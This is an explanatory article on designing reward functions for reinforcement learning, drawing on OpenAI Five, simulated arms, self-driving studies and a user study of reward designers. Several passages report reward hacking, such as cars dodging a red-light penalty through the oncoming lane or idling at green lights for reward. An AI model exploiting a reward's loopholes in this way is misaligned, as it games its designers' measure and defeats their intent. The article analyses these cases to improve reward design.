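# Reward function design in reinforcement learning: task expertise and tasks where only the outcome can be scored

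## What does a reward function do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward, without ever being shown the right answer. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mentions board games and steering stratospheric balloons among the problems that programs have learned to handle this way.

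A reward function is the rule that determines what earns reward, and somebody has to write it. Roy points out that many researchers never do, because they test their methods on standard benchmarks that already define a reward. Anyone who applies reinforcement learning to a new problem has to write one, and the project can succeed or fail depending on how they define it.

### A corridor with five squares

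The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The usual mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

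Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. It starts on square 1, and the goal is square 5. The state is the number of the square the agent is on, and the actions are left and right (a step left from square 1 leaves the agent where it is). The reward is 1 for the step that enters square 5 and 0 for every other step. An episode is one complete attempt, and it ends when the agent reaches square 5.

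The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards at successive steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects 0, 0, 0, 1, for a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. An agent that steps right, steps back and then walks to the goal needs six steps, and its return is $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. The shorter route has the higher return, although the reward function contains nothing about speed. With $\gamma = 1$, both returns would be 1, so they would provide no basis for favoring either route in training.

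The value function gives the expected return from each state. Under the best policy, squares 4, 3, 2 and 1 have values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The cost-to-go is the expected remaining cost of reaching the goal. If each step costs one unit, the same squares have costs-to-go of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An agent that already had these numbers would not need to learn anything more, because it could always step to the neighbouring square with the lower cost-to-go. Most reinforcement learning algorithms work mainly by estimating a value function from experience.

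### The reward and the task metric

The designer of the corridor presumably cares only about whether the agent reaches square 5. This is the task metric, the measure the designer uses to judge the trained agent, and it can differ from the reward.

Suppose the designer treats moving right as progress and gives a reward of 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left. The straight walk now earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 \approx 3.44$. An agent that walks to square 4 and then steps back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever earns about 6.16. The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. A reward function is valid when its best policy is also best by the task metric, so this one is invalid. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

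Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward into an optimisation problem of its own. They had evolution in mind, with natural selection as the designer, so they called the task metric "fitness". Fix an agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ of environments and a task metric $F$. The best reward function is then

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\,[F(h)]$$

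where $h$ is the whole history that the agent produces while it learns in environment $E$ from reward $r$. More recent work usually scores only the end product. In *MLREF* (2026), for example, the problem is to choose $R$ so as to maximise $F(\pi_R)$, where $\pi_R$ is the policy that comes out of training on $R$. The older version also counts performance during learning, so it favours rewards that teach quickly. In both versions the reward affects $F$ only by way of training, and so the best reward depends on the learner as well as on the task.

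A reward function can look very different from the task metric. Singh and colleagues put a simple learning agent in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many of them beat every reward based on hunger alone. The best one penalised thirst by giving −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty but −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. It gave positive rewards whenever the agent had just eaten.

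The size of the penalty strongly affected fitness, which peaked when the rewards for the two hungry states differed by 0.04. With some other reward functions, the agent gained so much from relieving thirst that it ate too seldom. Given unlimited time, the learning algorithm in this experiment converges on the best policy for whatever reward it receives. The penalty for thirst helped because the agent had only a limited lifetime in which to learn.

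All of this assumes that $F$ is already defined. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which studies a car-racing game, warns that a task metric can be as hard to define as a reward, because success may be too vague or too complicated to quantify. *RDA* (2026) replaces a fixed metric with a score for how well the trained policy's behaviour matches a text or video instruction.

### Two jobs that pull apart

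A reward function should define the task and be something an agent can learn from. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the distinction between these two roles to earlier work by Sorg and describe the second as leaving "bread crumbs" for the agent to follow.

The reward function's two jobs, expressing the designer's intent and guiding learning, conflict. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that a reward with added hints may be easy to learn from but lead the agent away from what the designer intended. At the other extreme, a reward given only for completing the task may match the intent but give a robot almost nothing to learn from. Adding rewards to guide learning towards the goal is called reward shaping. The reward for rightward steps was a crude attempt at it.

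Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, the standard introduction to reinforcement learning, advises designers to reward what they want achieved and to leave out how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should earn reward for winning and nothing for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes this advice and reports that practice "seldom adheres" to it. Rewards that match the task metric exactly are often hard to learn from, so experts search by trial and error for a substitute that trains faster. The paper also notes that Sutton and Barto depart from their own rule by giving one of the textbook's agents a bonus for trying moves it has not tried for a while, purely to make it explore.

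### Can every task be written as a reward?

The first job, defining the task, raises a question of principle. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (records of everything the agent observed and did) and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

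- Completeness: the preferences rank any two gambles, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when the same chance of C dilutes both.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions guarantee a utility $u$ for every history, and one could define the reward at each step as the change in utility. That reward would depend on the entire past, however. To get a reward that depends on the latest step alone, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must scale the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and do nothing else to it. The five conditions together hold exactly when

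$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history $h$. This is the return from the corridor again, written one step at a time, with a discount that may vary from step to step. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

Some reasonable goals fail the conditions. "Earn as much as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit" breaks independence, because mixing in a safe option can make a forbidden plan permissible and so reverse a preference. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds that the best policy for such a goal may have to include random choices, such as foraging with a probability of one half, whereas maximising the expected value of a single reward never requires randomness.

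Abel and colleagues give a simpler example. An agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the state is just the agent's position, no reward function defined on single states and actions ranks those four policies above all others.

Their smallest example of such a failure has two states and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, so a policy that takes the same action in both states is optimal too. Adding the previous move to the state fixes the grid task, because a reward for repeating that move is then easy to write. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) therefore presents the result as a limit on one way of writing goals down.

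These failures also occur in randomly chosen tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of those sets. They also give an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists, but it needs a list of the acceptable policies as input, and a designer who could list those for a hard task would have little need for reinforcement learning. If the task is only to reach a recognisable final state, the goal is easy to express with a reward of 1 for that state and 0 for everything else. The difficulty in such tasks is with the reward function's second job.

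### Sparse rewards and partial progress

A sparse reward is constant except at rare events such as success. A dense reward varies at most steps and is meant to show progress. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for entering square 5 is sparse, while a reward given at every step and equal to minus the distance to square 5 is dense.

An agent with a sparse reward moves more or less at random until its first success, because it has no feedback to guide it. In the five-square corridor this hardly matters, since random steps reach the goal after 20 moves on average. With 100 squares, the average is 9,900. If every step to the left sent the agent back to the start, a corridor of only 21 squares would take about two million moves on average.

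An outcome reward scores only the final result, while a process reward scores the individual steps. A teacher marking a sum gives an outcome reward if they mark only the answer, and a process reward if they mark each line of the working. An outcome reward is necessarily sparse in a long episode because it arrives only once.

The obvious remedy is to write a dense reward that is also valid, which takes knowledge that even someone who can do the task may lack. Recognising a result, describing how to reach it and scoring partial progress are different abilities. Anyone can see whether a Rubik's Cube is solved, and someone who has memorised a method can describe how to solve it. But few people could look at two scrambled cubes and say which is closer to being solved, because the cube's structure makes its appearance a poor guide to progress.

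Someone who can recognise the result of a task can provide a task metric, and with it a sparse reward. Someone who can describe a way to do the task can provide a policy, at least for the states along that way. Someone who can score partial progress can provide something close to a value function. This is the most demanding of the three abilities, because the scores have to make sense in every state the agent might reach, including many that no competent person would ever be in.

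Scoring states, knowing a method and recognising the result are different abilities, and having one does not readily provide another. Someone who could score every state, and who knew what each move does, could derive a policy by always moving to the best-scoring neighbouring state. Someone who knows a method can count how many of its steps remain from a given state, but that measures progress along the method, which may be far longer than the shortest route. Someone who can only recognise the result has to search for a way to reach it, as does an agent with a sparse reward.

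## Why does writing a reward function take knowledge of the task?

Someone who writes a dense reward by hand is trying to score partial progress, so the reward's terms largely reflect what that person knows. Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, say this requires both domain expertise and experience designing rewards. The designer has to know which quantities matter, how to trade them off against each other, which loopholes the simulator leaves open, and what kind of signal the algorithm can learn from. A good player or driver may understand the quantities and trade-offs well but know nothing about simulators or learning algorithms.

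### OpenAI Five's list of rewards

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a "hero", and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, beat the world champions. The task metric was simply winning. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless trained the program on a reward function with 21 entries, and winning is only one of them. The team wrote the list at the start of the project, from members' familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. Here are some of the entries:

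| Event | Reward | What the author had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | The task metric |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | Gold buys items that make a hero stronger |
| Dying | −1 | A dead hero is out of play for a while |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | A kill already earns a lot of gold and experience |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Barracks matter more than towers |
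| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Heroes who all crowd onto one path lose the resources on the others |

The reward function penalizes killing an enemy because the reward already counts the gold and experience that a kill brings in. These are so large that without the penalty, the agent would be rewarded too much for kills. Someone who knew only that kills are good would have added a bonus instead.

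A hero with a fraction $x$ of its full health has a health score of $(x + 1 - (1-x)^4)/2$. The first quarter of the health bar adds 0.47 to the score and the last quarter adds 0.13, so healing a hero that is nearly dead counts for much more than healing one that is almost at full health. The team also knew that heroes grow far more powerful as a game goes on, so the late game would produce most of the reward and most of the learning. To correct for this, they multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the time in minutes, which reduces a reward 45 minutes into a game to a tenth of its listed value.

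Other choices have more to do with the learning algorithm than with Dota. Each hero's reward $r_i$ mixes its own earnings $\rho_i$ with the team's average $\bar\rho$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Only $\tau = 1$ matches the goal, because a team wins or loses together. But at $\tau = 1$ a hero's reward also depends on what its four teammates did, and early in training that noise hides the effect of its own actions. Playing Dota can't teach anyone how $\tau$ affects learning. In a comparison of settings, $\tau = 0$ did best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

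The team added the lane penalty after watching the agents. Three paths, or lanes, connect the bases, and the agents had begun moving along one of them in a group of five and fighting whoever they met. This worked well in the short term but badly in the long term, so the team assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later comparison with and without these assignments showed little benefit, so the penalty may have been unnecessary even if the expert diagnosis was right.

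Even this reward was an imperfect measure of winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the program's learned parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues believe training had not produced this improvement because the change left the reward about the same.

### Why winning was enough in Go and chess

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go at a superhuman level with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward included no terms for territory or captured stones. The same approach then worked for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

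These programs learned by self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, because the opponents improve along with the learner. Even a very weak beginner wins about half the games that aren't drawn, because its opponent is equally weak. A result that is equally likely to be a win or a loss carries one bit of information, compared with an average of about 0.011 bits per attempt when success comes once in a thousand attempts. The Go program therefore had something to learn from almost immediately, unlike an agent wandering down a very long corridor.

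Board games also end fairly soon. Berner and colleagues put a typical game at 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go, compared with about 20,000 steps for Dota. AlphaGo Zero could also search ahead through possible continuations before it moved, which requires exact rules.

Dota too has opponents of equal strength and games that end, and the OpenAI team tested in a small-scale run whether rewarding only the result would be enough. The agent that learned from wins and losses alone reached 155 on the team's skill scale, where random play scores 0, a hand-scripted program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. It needed much more experience than an otherwise similar agent with the full reward, and played the opening less well.

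Discounting explains why the full list speeds up learning. The comparison agent discounted future rewards on a time scale of 180 seconds. At the start of a 45-minute game, the reward for winning is then worth a fraction $e^{-15}$ of its listed value, or about three ten-millionths, so the agent had practically only the other 20 entries to learn from in the opening. For the run without those entries, the team raised the discount factor to 0.99996, at which a win 20,000 steps away keeps about 45% of its value. The test was too small to show whether wins and losses alone could have produced a champion.

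### Moving an arm to a button

A robot arm has no opponent to make its early failures informative. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, worked with simulated human arms, complete with muscles, that learn to point at targets, follow them and press buttons. Designers of user interfaces can use such simulations before testing on people. The reward at each step has three parts:

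$$r_t = w_{\text{bonus}} f_{\text{bonus}} - w_{\text{distance}} f_{\text{distance}} - w_{\text{effort}} f_{\text{effort}}$$

The bonus is 1 in a goal state, such as the right button being down, and 0 otherwise. To write it, the designer only needs to be able to recognise success. The distance term also requires knowing that moving the fingertip closer to the button is usually progress. The effort term draws on the study of human movement. An arm can reach a button in infinitely many ways, and people tend to choose ones that take little effort.

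After training more than 500 policies, Selder and colleagues concluded that the distance term was essential and that the bonus ensured that the arm completed the task. Without the bonus, agents could learn to move to the button without pressing it. The effort term was often unnecessary, and they advise leaving it out unless the arm trembles. Knowing this in advance is useful because testing one change to the reward can take 12 to 72 hours of training.

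Knowing that closer is better doesn't determine the form of the distance term. Two of the candidates were the squared distance $d^2$ and the exponential form $(1 - e^{-10d})/10$. Both express that closer is better, but their slopes, $2d$ and $e^{-10d}$, determine how much the agent gains by moving slightly closer. With $d$ in metres, the slopes half a metre from the button are 1 for the squared form and 0.007 for the exponential one. A centimetre away, they are 0.02 and 0.90. The squared form therefore gives little guidance over the last centimetre, while the exponential form gives almost none half a metre away.

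### Driving in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy the system. Their reward function has eight terms. It rewards a car for reaching waypoints, keeping near the centre of the lane, pointing along the road and moving at a reasonable speed, and penalises it for hitting vehicles, hitting the edge of the road, crossing a red light and accelerating or turning too sharply.

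The designer has to size these terms relative to one another. A car gets 0.25 for each waypoint and has at most eight to reach in an episode. Hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second subtracts $C(1 + 0.1v)$. With $C = 1$, a crash at 36 km/h subtracts 2, as much as all eight waypoints earn. Moving along the road earns 0.00025 per step, or 0.0125 over the five seconds that typically separate two waypoints. That is a twentieth of the reward for a waypoint, presumably enough to discourage standing still but too little to compete with reaching waypoints.

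The researchers followed Gigaflow, an earlier self-play driving system, and gave each car random values for most of the reward weights, which the policy can see. A single policy thus learns to drive both cautiously and recklessly, and the designer can decide after training how much a collision should count. But somebody still has to choose the ranges the weights are drawn from. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) makes the same point about Gigaflow, that the design effort moves from shaping the reward to searching for a good distribution of weights.

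Knowing how to drive was not enough to write a reliable penalty for running red lights in one driving simulator. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car is penalized for crossing it. Some cars learned to run the light without a penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and passing beside the line. The penalty was a sound idea, but the line did not extend across the oncoming lane.

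The same group wants to reward cars for yielding but has not found a general procedure for deciding whether a car has yielded, although driving instructors make that judgement many times a day.

### What breaks in a new setting

Sisask and colleagues then tested their cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and two parts of the reward did not transfer. Their map of Tartu does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there, so they had not penalized driving past either kind without stopping. CARLA counts every failure to stop as a violation. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to deal with, so it drove on as they had intended it to in Tartu.

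The red-light term failed because the two simulators define the offence differently. The Tartu simulator penalises a car that touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. The researchers attributed about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this difference. The remaining 16% involved cars using the oncoming lane.

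In the arm example, a term for muscular effort has nothing to measure if electric motors replace the muscles. If the button is behind a partition, the distance term draws the finger into the partition. If the goal is to follow a moving target, a bonus that ends the episode on first contact ends the task as it begins. The definition of success needs rewriting only when the goal changes, but the hints, such as the effort and distance terms, can also fail when the body or the surroundings change.

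### Driving rewards that score a crash above staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is probably the largest review of hand-written rewards for a single task. It covers 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, ten of them in detail and mostly with help from the original researchers. It introduces eight sanity checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning.

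| Sanity check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for ways of driving as well as outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 clearly paid for ways of driving, and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 of these examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 tolerated more than a drunk teenage driver poses |
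| Can the agent learn a loophole? | No catastrophic case; one racing agent was held back by a reward for staying mid-track |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Does it count something twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper describe the problem incompletely? | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking place. The reward published with the CARLA simulator gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crash earns about 501 points and staying parked earns 0. Whoever chose those weights surely did not value a crash that highly, so the weights only make sense as a signal for the agent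 to learn from.

Two reward functions ranked the parked car first, and the review examined how many successful trips would make up for one crash under each. One, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. A crossing takes about 4 seconds, and an episode lasts at most 20 seconds.

- A successful crossing returns $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$.
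- Staying put for the whole episode returns $-100 \times 0.01 = -1$.
- Crashing halfway across returns $-10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1$.

A success is therefore 1.8 better than staying put, and a crash is 9.1 worse, so it takes $9.1 / 1.8 \approx 5.06$ successes to balance one crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long. Counting half a crossing for the crash itself, driving and staying put earn the same reward at $(5.06 + 0.5) \times 0.02 \approx 0.11$ km per crash. A car that gets further than that between crashes earns more reward by driving. This calculation ignores discounting, but applying a factor of 0.99 per step, which approximates what the agent trained with, only raises the result to about 0.14 km.

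The strictest of the nine rewards, from LeTS-Drive, has its indifference point at 1.02 km per crash. The reviewers estimate that a car at that level would crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which means those drivers go roughly 2,000 km per crash. The estimate assumes that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so sober drivers of the same age go about 75,000 km per crash. For the junction reward's indifference point to match the drunk teenagers' crash rate, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000, and to match the sober teenagers' rate it would have to rise to nearly 7 million.

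The designers set the small crash penalties by what the agent could learn from at the time, so the penalties are a poor measure of how bad a crash is. Keeping them small was reasonable, because a beginner that loses 7 million points per crash will quickly learn never to move. Knox's group accepts that this can happen, and suggests starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. These were also research projects in simulation, one of them in a racing game, and the cars were not about to go on a public road.

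Trial and error produces this sort of compromise. The final weights suit one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training, and the next user seldom learns which parts reflect the driving task and which reflect the algorithm. Knox and colleagues suspect that designing rewards by trial and error is just as common outside driving, though their evidence is informal conversation with other researchers.

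### Do simple rewards and more computation make this unnecessary?

Some researchers think that all this expertise is a crutch. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, make the best case for this in driving. Their reward is essentially the share of the route that the car completes:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in the current step. The factors $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward during minor offences such as speeding. Serious infractions end the episode, and $T$ is an extra deduction of 1 for collisions and running red lights.

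They compared this with the reward from an earlier system, Roach, which rewards the car for matching a speed, position and direction calculated by hand-written rules. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for infractions. When each policy update used 256 steps of experience, the Roach reward did better, scoring 34 to the simple reward's 21. With 1,024 steps per update, the score with the simple reward rose to 38, while the score with the Roach reward fell to 2. A later version of the simple-reward system improved from 31 to 64 as training grew from 10 million to 300 million steps.

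Some cars trained with the Roach reward also learned to wait at green lights. A stationary car at a red light received the full reward for correct speed, and red lights in CARLA last a long time, so a car could earn more by staying still through the green and waiting for the next red. The simple reward avoids this problem because a car can complete at most 100% of a route. In this case, the expert hints limited what extra computation could achieve.

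The simple reward still contains a lot of expertise. Its designers had to decide which offences end an episode and which merely reduce the reward. They also had to know that an untrained policy cannot avoid uncomfortable driving, so a comfort factor of zero would leave it with no reward. When they moved to nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, they had to add a bonus for surviving, because episodes there always last 15 seconds and a car that arrived early had no reason to avoid a crash afterwards. A version of the reward tuned to nuPlan's scoring formula gained about 2.5 points there. In preliminary tests in CARLA, it made the driving worse, because a car standing still already earned full marks for comfort and speed. Cars in nuPlan cannot stay parked because they start at the speed of the recorded human driver.

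More computation does not settle every question about behaviour either. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained driving policies by self-play for $10^{11}$ steps, once with a simple reward and once with a complex reward. Both had trouble transferring to traffic that followed a standard rule-based model, and the transfer gap was larger with the complex reward. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers which maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

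Performance also depends on more than an expertly designed reward. The Tartu team modelled its reward closely on Gigaflow's, yet its cars scored about 30 on a CARLA benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93. Gigaflow's network was ten times larger and had trained on CARLA's own maps.

The simple reward also depends on knowing the path in advance, which a route planner provides in driving. Every metre along the path counts as progress, so the car gets feedback from its first few metres. Without a known path, an equally simple reward would be 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else.

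## How often do experts get it wrong, and what helps them?

The review of driving rewards found faults in most of them, but it could not establish how often an expert's reward is wrong because driving has no agreed task metric. Booth and colleagues picked a task small enough to check this exactly. They first surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, then watched 30 people design rewards.

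### Thirty experts and four numbers

The task is a version of Singh and colleagues' grid, where a thirsty agent has to drink before it can eat. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode has 200 steps, and the task metric is again the number of steps without hunger.

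A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither, in that order. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1], and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. A participant could have used those four numbers as the reward function without changing them.

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The corners containing food and water change from one agent to the next, so a good reward has to work in every layout. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and compared that policy's score on the task metric with the best possible score.

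Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid. Even on the smaller grid, 8 of the 18 rewards failed in the hardest layout. Almost all participants (97%) had added unnecessary shaping.

### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

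Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each state is. P25, for example, gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being both, as the worst. P25 also judged that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. These numbers are quite sensible as ratings of single moments, since an agent that isn't thirsty is at least ready to eat. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and it can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking.

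Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the worst case on the small grid, and that drinking at every step keeps thirst away. Ignoring discounting, a trip to the food goes like this:

- The agent gets there without becoming thirsty with probability $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. Otherwise it has to turn back unfed.
- If it does get there, the nine steps earn $9 \times 0.3 = 2.7$.
- It can then eat until thirst strikes, which takes ten meals on average. Nine of these earn 1 each and the last earns −0.35, for a total of 8.65.
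- It walks back hungry and thirsty, which costs 9, and earns 0.3 for its first drink.

A successful trip therefore earns about 2.65 over 29 steps, while standing at the water for 29 steps earns 8.7. Counting failed trips, an agent that keeps trying to eat averages about −0.08 per step. Over a whole episode that comes to about −17, compared with 60 for an agent that never leaves the water and stays hungry.

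The same calculation for another participant, P23, who submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], shows why a reward can be valid in one layout and not in another:

| Average per step | Stay at the water | Fetch food 3 steps away | Fetch food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| P25's reward | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23's reward | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Booth and colleagues likewise found P23's reward valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones. P23 had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but the reward P23 submitted gives 0.5 for that state. Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating.

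Designers probably make this mistake outside this grid too. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many known cases of reward hacking to designers misjudging what small rewards add up to. Their example is a racing agent that circles through the same checkpoints forever instead of finishing. Booth and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people with no training in the field made the same mistake when asked to reward an agent by hand.

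### A reward that suits only one algorithm

A reward can be valid and still work only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. A reward is overfitted if it performs better than some alternative in the setting where the designer tested it but worse than that alternative across a wider range of settings.

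To see how much the setting matters, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the 6-by-6 grid, ten agents per reward, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. The algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Here tau was 0.07, so the rankings agreed on only about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs. Changing the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates) gave a tau of 0.11.

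In one of the extreme cases, agents trained on the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] with a discount factor of 0.99 spent only 2 to 10 steps per episode fed, compared with 43 to 51 steps when the discount factor was 0.8. A likely reason is that an agent losing 1 at every step has a return near −100 with the higher discount factor and near −5 with the lower one, and Q-learning takes much longer to move its estimates to −100.

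A tau of 0.07 probably overstates the problem somewhat. The researchers had removed only the most obviously invalid rewards from the 5,196, and a designer would never consider many of the rest. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a given reward. And each score was an average over only ten agents, so chance differences pull tau towards zero.

A second experiment avoids some of these objections. It used 107 rewards that participants had written and that were valid in the easy layouts, and compared Q-learning with three neural network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Of the six pairs of algorithms, only PPO and A2C agreed to any real extent, with a tau of 0.25. The plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best reward for both.

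The participants overfitted too. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of the three neural-network algorithms. "Clearly better" here means four more fed steps in a 200-step episode, which is a fairly low bar, but some gaps were much larger. With DDQN, a reward that participant P20 discarded kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the one P20 submitted.

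Tuning a reward while developing one algorithm undermines comparisons with others. If a team tunes a reward for algorithm A and then tests algorithm B on the same reward, A may win only because the reward suits it. Similarly, when researchers remove one component of an algorithm to find out whether it helps, performance may drop only because they tuned the reward with that component in place. The problem is worse if the tuned reward also serves as the score. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as an adjustable setting of the learning algorithm. Each algorithm could then train on whatever reward suits it, and researchers would use the fixed one to judge which did better.

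These results all come from one small grid. Of the 30 participants, 29 were students, seven of them undergraduates, and they had only an hour. An engineer with a month would surely notice an agent that never eats. But an engineer's reward usually has more than four numbers, and nobody can calculate the best policy for a real car to check the reward against it. I would not read 47% as an estimate for professional work, but it does show that training in reinforcement learning is not enough to prevent the mistake.

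### Treating the written reward as evidence

P23's reward produced the right behaviour in one layout and the wrong behaviour in another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed agents designed to allow for this. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind, and assume much less about other environments.

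The method starts from a model of the designer. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would express the designer's real intent, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

where $\xi$ is the path the agent takes in $\tilde M$ when it follows $\tilde w$, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that path (such as the number of steps on grass), and $\beta$ is the assumed skill of the designer. In words, designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

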